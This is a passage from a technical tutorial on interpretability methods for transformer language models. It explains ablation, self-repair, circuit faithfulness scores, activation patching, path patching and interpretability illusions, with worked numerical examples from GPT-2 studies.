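Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They scored each attention head and MLP block by how much ablating it changed the model's output. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of resample ablation and 33% of the effect of mean ablation.

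They explain these gaps by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which may resemble the activation for a different prompt or conflict with the rest of the residual stream. All four variants delete the same information, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must be spoofing. Optimal ablation does no more damage on average than the others, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average damage from a mixture is at least as large as the damage from the best constant.

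Zero ablation also distorted the ranking of components. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with those from matched prompts, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. These results are for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and zeroing a whole block usually disturbs the residual stream far more than zeroing one neuron, so the gaps may be smaller for neurons. Mean ablation is still a safer default than zero ablation.

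### What a drop establishes

If ablating a neuron lowers the logit difference, the model relies on that neuron for something on these prompts, but the result doesn't show what. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations represent that the text is in English, that it is about the Colosseum, and that it is a statement about a location. Removing a component that carries any of this information could lower the logit of "Rome", so a drop doesn't prove that the component stores where the Colosseum is.

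The choice of dataset for the mean can narrow the possible explanations for an ablation's effect. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies across the dataset. If half the prompts have the form "The keys near the cabinet" and half "The key near the cabinet", the average activation keeps the information that a verb comes next but not whether the subject is plural. An average over general text would remove both.

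Mean ablation can completely hide a neuron's effect if the mean comes from an unbalanced dataset. For example, if a neuron's activation is 4 on every plural prompt and 1 on every singular one, its mean over a dataset of only plural prompts is 4. Ablation then changes nothing on those prompts, even if the neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

A small drop is also hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the effect of removing random neurons from the same layer. Finding no drop is even weaker evidence, because other components may duplicate the neuron's contribution or compensate for its loss.

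### Self-repair

Later components often respond to an ablation in a way that restores part of the output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the direct effect.

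After an ablation, a later component may take over the missing work, as backup heads do on the IOI task when a researcher removes the heads that normally copy the name. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either input is enough.

Or a later component may have been erasing part of the signal, as some heads do in GELU-4L. If an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

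The final normalisation can also offset some of the loss. If the standard deviation of the final stream falls from S to S′, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

assuming that no other component reacts. This is why the logit of 14 in the earlier LayerNorm example fell by 0.18 instead of 0.30.

#### How large it is

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention and MLP layers from a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that test factual recall. When they removed a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. This is the most quoted figure for such recovery, and Heimersheim and Nanda use it as a rough guide. If a component adds X to the logit, later layers restore about 0.7X, and the remaining 0.3X is usually still large enough to notice.

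However, the 70% combines backup by attention layers with reduced erasure by MLP layers, and it applies only to middle layers. Early layers have almost no direct effect, so such a percentage would mean little there. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain self-repair in general.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several models on ordinary training text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they removed a head in a later layer, the rest of the model often partly compensated for the loss, but the amount of this repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. They reject simple rules such as "late heads are 70% repaired".

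They also found that changes in the final normalisation alone offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They call this figure directional rather than precise, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to remove extreme values. Capping can shift the average a lot. For example, offsets of −40%, 20% and 80% average 20%, but 33% after capping.

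The 30% also refers to the correct token's logit, and normalisation probably offsets much less of a logit difference, as in the earlier example. Zero ablation makes the problem worse. Zeroing one head in Pythia 160M lowered the divisor on all of the selected tokens, while resampling lowered it on 91%. Holding the divisor at its original value removes this source of repair.

#### Evidence on neurons

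McGrath and colleagues ablated layers, and Rushing and Nanda ablated heads, so neither percentage applies directly to removing one neuron. A typical neuron's output is smaller and may cause less of a response, but the neuron may also have more near-duplicates.

The evidence is better for neurons that do the repairing. Rushing and Nanda removed one head from each of four models, including GPT-2 small, and measured the response of every neuron in the final MLP layer. A few neurons often accounted for a large share of the repair. In Llama 7B, the largest contributor among the layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the head was removed.

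It is hard to predict which neurons will respond when a component is removed. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons made small changes that mostly cancelled out.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that "repair" may be the wrong word, because later units, such as neurons, already oppose the component in the intact model and ablation only releases this opposition. The paper tests this idea on four instruction-tuned models and on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

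Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse the output of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their outputs. But when they removed a layer's output completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output. If the next layer had only stopped opposing that output, the similarity would have risen to about zero, so some active compensation may also occur. They caution that such an extreme removal puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use.

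The pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model but not in GPT-2, so results from GPT-2 small may not carry over to other small models.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports self-repair even when heads remain active but have their weights rounded to 4 bits. The paper splits the recovery into weaker suppression, backup and normalisation, which correspond to the three mechanisms above.

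#### Finding the components that compensate

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much one component u compensates for the removal of a set S:

repair(u | S) = m(S ablated) − m(S ablated, u frozen)

Here m measures behaviour, and freezing u means holding it at its value from the normal run, so that it can't respond to the ablation. Suppose the logit difference is 1.5 normally, 1.3 after we ablate a neuron, and 1.1 if we also freeze a later neuron. The later neuron contributes 0.2 of repair, because without its response the ablation would have lowered the logit difference by 0.4 instead of 0.2.

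The paper applies this calculation to attention heads, but it also works for neurons. In GPT-2 small, a researcher can repeat it for every neuron in the later layers. Freezing all of those neurons at once is a useful first step because it takes less compute and shows whether they compensate at all.

### From one component to a set

Most behaviours depend on many components, so researchers also need to test sets of them, called circuits. Arora and colleagues use two scores. Let m(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and m(∅) its value when every component under study is ablated. For a set C, m(C) is the value when only C is left intact, and m(C̄) is the value when only C is ablated. Then

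faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

An ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour survives without the set, so a lower score is better, which makes the name confusing.

Here are invented results for two sets of neurons, A and B, on plural prompts:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
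| Full model | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Everything ablated | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Only the set intact | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Only the set ablated | 0.54 | 1.14 |
| Faithfulness | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Completeness | 0.20 | 0.70 |

For both sets, faithfulness is (1.26 − 0.30) / (1.50 − 0.30) = 0.80. Completeness is (0.54 − 0.30) / 1.20 = 0.20 for A and (1.14 − 0.30) / 1.20 = 0.70 for B. Each set can produce most of the behaviour alone, but so can the neurons outside B. A description of B would therefore miss much of how the model chooses the verb, and faithfulness alone wouldn't reveal this.

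Subtracting m(∅) matters because the fully ablated model still scores "are" higher by 0.30, perhaps due to a general bias. If we only divided by the full model's 1.50, both sets would have a faithfulness of 84%, and an empty set would have 20%.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the neurons outside the set make the right answer less likely. "Everything" means every component of the type under study. If that type is neurons, the attention heads may run as normal throughout. The scores then don't show which heads the behaviour depends on.

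### How the scores shift with the method

Miller and colleagues tested how robust such scores are, mainly on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The researchers who found this circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They had replaced each head's output with its mean at every token position where the circuit didn't include that head. Their score was a plain ratio that didn't subtract m(∅).

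Several reasonable changes to the procedure moved the result:

- Resampling gave lower scores than the mean.
- Ignoring token positions, so that a head was either in the circuit everywhere or nowhere, also lowered the scores.
- Ablating connections raised the scores substantially. This changes what one component passes to another but leaves the component's other connections intact. With specific token positions, the median was well over 100%.
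- Averaging over more prompts to compute the mean activations raised the score.

The result also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The ratio for a single prompt can become very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues saw outliers of tens of thousands of percent. It is safer to average first, as the formulas above do, and to report the spread across prompts as well.

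A circuit can match the full model well on average but fail badly on individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. With resample ablation, the IOI circuit and a circuit for completing code documentation both failed on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

Ablation methods can also give different results because they test different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary under resample ablation, which preserves this information, but essential under zero ablation, which removes it. Three circuit-finding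 algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they made none once the reference circuit matched the type of ablation they used.

Studies that report a faithfulness score need to state the replacement value, the dataset that value came from, the token positions and the order of averaging. Comparing scores across studies is risky because Miller and colleagues reviewed seven studies and found that no two used the same settings.

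### Scaling a neuron up or down

Ablation tests only one alternative to the normal activation. A graded version multiplies the activation by a factor α:

a → αa

With α = 1 the model is unchanged, and α = 0 is zero ablation. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the neuron, values above 1 strengthen it, and negative values reverse its effect. Arora and colleagues varied α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 for a neuron involved in naming state capitals. They also used factors as low as −4 on groups of neurons.

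The resulting curve can show effects that a single ablation misses. If the logit difference is 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 0, 1 and 2, the neuron's effect is roughly linear. If it is 1.48, 1.50 and 1.90, zero ablation would suggest that the neuron hardly matters, although doubling its activation has a large effect. Perhaps other components compensate when the neuron is removed but not when its activation is doubled, or perhaps a later neuron responds only above a threshold. Freezing the later components would help distinguish these explanations.

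Patrawala and colleagues used the same approach on whole layers. As they scaled a layer's output from zero to twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition increased almost linearly. Beyond that point it began to weaken, so results from extreme scaling may not describe normal behaviour. For a neuron, a sensible limit is the range of activations recorded on ordinary text.

Scaling has two other drawbacks. It does almost nothing when the neuron's activation is near zero, so testing whether the neuron could affect such a prompt requires setting its activation to a typical active value instead. It also treats zero as the neutral point. A version centred on the mean ā is

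a → ā + α(a − ā)

where α = 0 is now mean ablation. For the neuron with a mean of 5 and an activation of 3, doubling gives 6 with the ordinary formula and 1 with the centred one. The first strengthens the neuron's push towards "are", while the second exaggerates how far the activation is below its usual level. To test what the neuron contributes on this particular prompt, the centred version is usually the better choice.

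## Activation patching: swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching runs a model on one prompt but replaces one component's activation with its activation on another prompt. If the prompts differ in a single detail, a change in the output shows that the component's activation depends on that detail and that the model uses the difference. Ablation removes everything a component contributes, so it can't isolate one detail.

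### The procedure

The clean prompt is "The keys near the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt is "The key near the cabinet". These labels are only a convention, since both prompts are grammatical. We measure the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" on both prompts.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save its activations and record the logit difference, say 1.5.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, say −2.5.
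3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation at one position with the saved clean value.
4. Record the new logit difference and rescale it:

score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component and position of interest.

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. Scores can fall outside this range, for example when a patch makes the model favour "is" even more. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this scale throughout.

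The late neuron from the direct logit attribution example had an activation of 4 at "cabinet" on the plural prompt and 1 on the singular one, and it accounted for 0.225 logits of the difference between the prompts. If no later component responds and the normalisation stays the same, patching the 4 into the singular run raises the logit difference from −2.5 to −2.275, for a score of 0.056. Low scores like this are normal for single neurons when many of them contribute to the same effect.

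### From layers to neurons

The first token, "The", is the same in both prompts, and each token in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations there are identical and patching them has no effect. Testing all 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small at each of the other four positions would take 147,456 runs for this one pair, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts of the model and moving to smaller ones.

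Patching the whole residual stream after each layer takes 48 runs. Before the first layer, the score is 1 at the subject's position, because the prompts don't yet differ anywhere else. After the last layer, it is 1 at "cabinet", because the model predicts the next word from that position alone. The attention heads that carry the subject's number forward are in the layers where the score falls at the subject and rises at "cabinet".

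The next sweep covers the 144 heads (576 runs) and the 12 MLP blocks (48 runs). If two MLP blocks score highly at one position, testing all of their neurons there takes another 6,144 runs. Gradient-based approximations can further narrow the list of neurons to test.

This search can miss neurons that cancel each other. If one neuron in a block raises the logit difference by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the block may score zero, and a researcher who skips it will miss both. The scores of small parts also don't reliably add up to the score of a larger one. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda usually found that patching several neighbouring MLP layers together gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects.

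In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) patched single units in GPT-2 to study the same behaviour. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, one of which matches the running pair ("The mother behind the cars"). For each unit, they kept the prompt fixed, inserted the value the unit takes when the subject's number is reversed, and measured the change in the ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities. They count 768 neurons per layer in GPT-2 small, which is the width of the residual stream, so their units are not the 3,072 neurons inside each MLP block.

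### What a prompt pair holds constant

Swapping activations between two prompts can miss neurons that affect the output in the same way on both. GPT-2's continuation of "The keys near the cabinet" depends on the subject's number, but also on the text being English and a verb being likely to come next. The last two are also true of "The key near the cabinet", so a neuron that raises the logit of every verb should have about the same activation on both prompts. Swapping the two values therefore changes almost nothing, even though ablating the neuron might change the output considerably.

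Different prompt pairs isolate different parts of the model's processing. In Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example, patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it processes the language. A pair whose prompts end with "in the city of" and "in the country of" shows where the model selects which fact about the Colosseum to recall.

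Patching can't detect anything that both prompts share. If a neuron adds 0.3 in favour of "are" whatever the subject, its score is zero, even though it affects every prediction. The two prompts also need the same number of tokens and the same structure, because otherwise a position in one has no clear counterpart in the other.

### The indirect-object task

The standard test case for patching is the indirect object identification (IOI) task from the section on ablation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

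They explained most of this behaviour with 26 attention heads, which include these groups:

- **Duplicate token heads** detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared.
- **S-inhibition heads** carry this information to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers' attention away from "John". (S stands for subject.)
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
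- **Negative name mover heads** lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- **Backup name mover heads** are the backup heads mentioned under self-repair.

Neurons also play some part, since GPT-2 small could still do the task with any one MLP block after the first removed, but not with all of them removed. Wang and colleagues left the details to later work, so the evidence from this task is about attention heads.

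The task shows how much depends on the corrupted prompt. The names in the clean prompt are Mary, John and John, in that order. A researcher could change them in several ways, which Heimersheim and Nanda compare:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | where the model represents the answer's name or its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | where it represents the answer's name, since the position is unchanged |
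| Mary, John, Alice | where it detects that a name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | anything that depends on the names |

Zhang and Nanda measured the effect of this choice on 500 prompts, counting a head as found if its score was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they replaced the first two names with random ones instead, they found all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads.

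The second result makes sense because S-inhibition heads steer attention between names in the prompt. Restoring their output can't bring back "Mary" if the corrupted prompt doesn't contain that name. A researcher who had tried only one type of corruption would have missed an essential part of the mechanism.

### The two directions

The procedure above inserts clean activations into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. It tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse. It inserts corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour needs the clean activation. For noising, the score is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes:

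score = (LD_clean − LD_patched) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The two directions can give opposite answers. Suppose that components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the output is 1 either when both are on (AND) or when at least one is (OR):

| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
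| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND case, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still off, but corrupting A removes the whole output. The same is true of B, so only noising reveals either component. In the OR case, restoring A is enough to turn the output on, but corrupting A has no effect because B is still on. Again the same is true of B, so only denoising reveals either component.

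The running pair would be an OR case if two attention heads each carried the plural to "cabinet" and either alone was enough. Backup heads create a similar situation because they can compensate for the loss of a component, so noising can miss it.

A neuron that fires only if the subject is plural and a verb is due would be an AND case. A verb is due in both example prompts, so that input is already on in the corrupted run, and restoring the plural signal is enough to make the neuron fire. If the corrupted prompt were a string of random words, both inputs would be off, and restoring only one would not make the neuron fire. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for a first search.

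They also give an example in which denoising finds only the last step of a mechanism. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Restoring the neuron's activation restores the answer, because that activation already includes the head's contribution. Restoring only the head's output fails, because the word "Peace" is still missing. A neuron with a denoising score near 1 may therefore be the last of many necessary components, and noising is needed to find the earlier ones.

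### Choosing a measure

Logit difference can give a false positive. If a patch disrupts the model so badly that every token gets the same logit, the logit difference is zero. In the running pair, this gives a score of (0 + 2.5) / 4, or 0.63, although the model can no longer predict anything. The corrupted run strongly favours "is", so any damage that weakens this preference looks like a partial recovery.

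The following invented example compares the measures. In the corrupted run, the probability of "is" equals the total probability of all tokens other than "are" and "is". The patches change only the logits of these two verbs.

| Run | Logit difference | Score | Probability of "are" | Log-probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | −2.5 | 0 | 3.9% | −3.23 |
| Patch restores the plural | −0.5 | 0.5 | 14.0% | −1.96 |
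| Patch damages both verbs | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.8% | −3.58 |
| Patch raises both verbs equally | −2.5 | 0 | 5.7% | −2.87 |

Logit difference can't distinguish a patch that restores the plural from one that does damage. Probability and log-probability can, because the first patch makes "are" more likely and the second makes it less likely. However, these two metrics also rise when a patch raises both verbs equally, which has nothing to do with grammatical number. Accuracy (whether the model prefers "are" to "is") is the same in all four rows.

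Another weakness of probability is that the same change in logits can have a large or small effect on it, depending on the starting value. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Log-probability has the same problem when the probability is already near 100%, because it can hardly rise further.

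When accuracy is the metric, whichever component pushes the logit difference past the threshold appears responsible for the whole effect. If ten neurons each add 0.3 to a logit difference of −2.5, none of them changes the answer alone. If a researcher restores them one after another, the answer changes only at the ninth, which takes the total from −0.1 to 0.2. Accuracy is more useful at the end of a study, for checking whether a full set of components produces the right answer.

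Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can also hide components that harm performance. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, which was too little for the head to count as detected. With three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005, and they could detect neither negative head. They detected both heads in both cases when they measured logit difference instead.

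Logit difference is the best main measure of a neuron's effect, provided the researcher also checks the log-probability of the right answer. If the logit difference recovers but the right answer becomes less likely, the patch has probably just damaged the model.

### Random noise or replacement words

A researcher can add random noise to the vectors of the important tokens instead of writing a corrupted prompt. A common version draws the noise from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Adding noise works for any prompt, but it gives the model an input that no text could produce.

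Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacement words on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the end of the landmark's name. With noise, the scores peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls the fact. The peak was much weaker with replacement words. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

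Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks compared with replacement. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. On a task where GPT-2 small must predict a year later than a given one, the two methods found almost entirely different attention heads, and the replacement results agreed better with earlier studies.

The IOI task offers a possible explanation. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. When a word was replaced, they behaved the same way, but with the two names' roles swapped. When noise was added, they split their attention, with 26% on the right name and 21% on the other. The noise therefore disrupted how the heads work as well as removing information about the answer.

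Restoring the S-inhibition heads then gave a score of 1.04 with replacement words but only 0.49 with noise. These heads normally determine where the name movers attend, so the low score probably reflects damage elsewhere in the model. Zhang and Nanda treat this explanation as tentative, but they recommend replacement words whenever a suitable pair exists. In the agreement task, "key" and "keys" are a suitable pair because each is one token.

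### Interaction effects

The AND and OR cases are extremes of a more general problem: a component's effect can depend on what the other components are doing. Suppose the logit difference is

LD = A + B + 2AB

where A and B are again 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting A in the clean run leaves only B, so the logit difference falls to 1, a cost of 3. Restoring A in the corrupted run gains only 1. On the rescaled measure, A scores 0.75 in one direction and 0.25 in the other.

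The gap of 2 comes from the term 2AB, which contributes only when both components are on. Because A and B are interchangeable, corrupting either one alone lowers the output by 3. These two drops add up to 6, more than the total difference of 4, while the separate gains add up to only 2.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the same decomposition holds for any component of a transformer:

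noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Treating the denoising effect as the component's own effect is partly a convention, because the denoising effect is what the component does when everything else is in its corrupted state, and a different corrupted prompt can change it. The interaction is +1 in the AND case and −1 in the OR case.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using three unrelated names as the corruption. Two heads show how large the interaction can be. (L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.)

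| Head | Own effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, a name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L8H6, an S-inhibition head | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |

L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads by its own effect but twelfth by noising, while L8H6 ranks first by noising but 133rd by its own effect. Restoring L8H6 does nothing because the corrupted prompt contains neither of the original names, so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. These rankings are based on averages, and the effects varied widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the head's own effect was larger than its average.

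#### When the directions agree

The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. It depends on how much the component's output changes between the prompts, how much the rest of the residual stream changes, and how nonlinear the remaining layers are. The interaction is zero if any of these is zero.

For subject-verb agreement, the two patching directions ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996, so the choice of direction will probably make little difference to which heads look important for the running pair of prompts. The correlation was 0.919 for IOI with the names swapped and 0.509 for IOI with three unrelated names. It was sometimes much lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for IOI with three unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium.

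It is less clear whether this holds for neurons. A neuron's output usually changes less than a head's, which makes the interaction smaller. But the neuron's own effect is also smaller, so the interaction could still be a large share of its score.

#### Measuring the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction rather than trying to remove it. This is cheap, since it takes only one patched run in each direction:

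interaction = LD_clean − LD_denoised − LD_noised + LD_corrupted

For A in the formula above, this is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. A large value means that the component's score depends on the state of the rest of the model.

Ranking components only by their own effects would create new errors. On the IOI task, all nine heads that detect and track the repeated name ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by its own effect. Noising, however, ranked four backup heads too low, between 15th and 128th, whereas their own effects placed them between fourth and 12th.

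A single interaction value also doesn't identify which other components are responsible. Ablating the name movers barely changed the effects of three of those four backup heads, even though these three had negative interactions, which might suggest that they duplicate the name movers. To find which components do interact, a researcher has to patch them together, but GPT-2 small has about 680 million pairs of neurons, and larger groups are even less practical to search. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret their results partly because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do.

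Joint patches can also produce surprising results. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads helped when the circuit was intact but favoured the wrong name when it was ablated. The effects of ablating MLP blocks don't simply add up either. On the task with years, ablating one early block lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107.

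### Path patching

Ordinary patching lets a changed activation affect every later component. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen route, so it can test whether one component affects the output through another. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) formalizes it as a way to state and test claims about such routes.

Suppose an early neuron detects the plural at "keys", and a researcher thinks that a particular attention head carries its signal to "cabinet". The test takes four steps:

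1. Run both prompts and save the activations.
2. Take the residual stream that the head reads at "keys" on the plural prompt, and replace only the neuron's contribution with its contribution from the singular prompt.
3. Recompute the head's output from this altered stream, with its other inputs unchanged.
4. Run the plural prompt again with the new head output, let the later layers respond, and measure the logit difference.

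If the logit difference falls, the model uses the connection between the neuron and the head. Ordinary patching of the neuron might also lower it if the neuron affected the output through another head.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They first patched each head's path to the logits and found three name movers and two negative name movers. They then patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. The patched paths could pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads. A researcher studying neurons would need to decide which MLP blocks a path may pass through, because a "direct" effect that includes MLP blocks differs from the one measured by direct logit attribution.

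Path patching is harder to apply to a full model because connections far outnumber components. It is most useful after ordinary patching has narrowed the search to a few neurons and heads.

### What a positive result establishes

A high score shows that the model's output depends on how the component's activation differs between the two prompts, but not what the component represents in general. A neuron that fires on "keys" but on no other plural noun could get the same score on the running example as a neuron that fires on all plurals. Repeating the test with other nouns would distinguish them.

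Which neurons matter also depends on sentence structure. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the verb comes directly after the subject. A neuron that matters for "The keys near the cabinet" may therefore be irrelevant for "The keys". The most important units overlapped more between sentences with similar structures, so a result from "The keys near the cabinet" is more likely to hold for "The mother behind the cars" than for "The keys".

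Heimersheim and Nanda recommend different prompts for different stages of a study. Narrow prompt pairs are best for finding candidate components, because they show which detail a component responds to. To confirm a proposed set of components, a researcher needs a wide range of prompts that vary everything the set is supposed to handle. The researcher then corrupts all activations outside the set and measures how faithfully the set reproduces the full model's behavior on these prompts. Even with many prompts, the results apply only to the kind of prompt tested. Patching also combines activations from two texts, which can put the model in a state that neither text would produce.

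## Interventions that give the right answer by an unnatural route

A patched model can produce the expected answer through a pathway it never uses on real text. The result then seems to confirm a false claim about how the model normally works. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. The clearest cases involve patching along directions found by an optimiser, not patching a single neuron or a whole component.

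### States that no text produces

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, 4 on plural prompts and 1 on singular ones. Patching only the first neuron from a plural prompt into a singular run gives (4, 1), a combination that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is almost unavoidable. Some single-neuron patch will create an unnatural combination unless every combination of the neurons' individual values occurs naturally.

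They also show how such a patch can mislead. In their example, a layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the model's decision depends on the sign of y. On real inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so these two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ matter. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1), so y is 1. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), so y is −1.

Patching h₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. A researcher might conclude that the model uses h₂ to make the decision, although h₁ cancels it on every real input. Patching h₁ and h₂ together leaves y at 1, which shows that this conclusion is wrong. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical models.

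### A direction that only looks causal

Researchers can also patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch changes only how far the activations extend along v:

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Here h comes from the prompt being run and h′ from the other prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network to show what can go wrong. It has three hidden units and simply copies its input x to its output y:

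h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third contributes to the output. The table shows what happens when we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
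| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the right answer without changing h₃. The difference in h₁ determines the size of the patch, and the patch raises h₂ to 2, a value h₂ never has on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In this network, the single-unit patches all lead to the correct conclusion.

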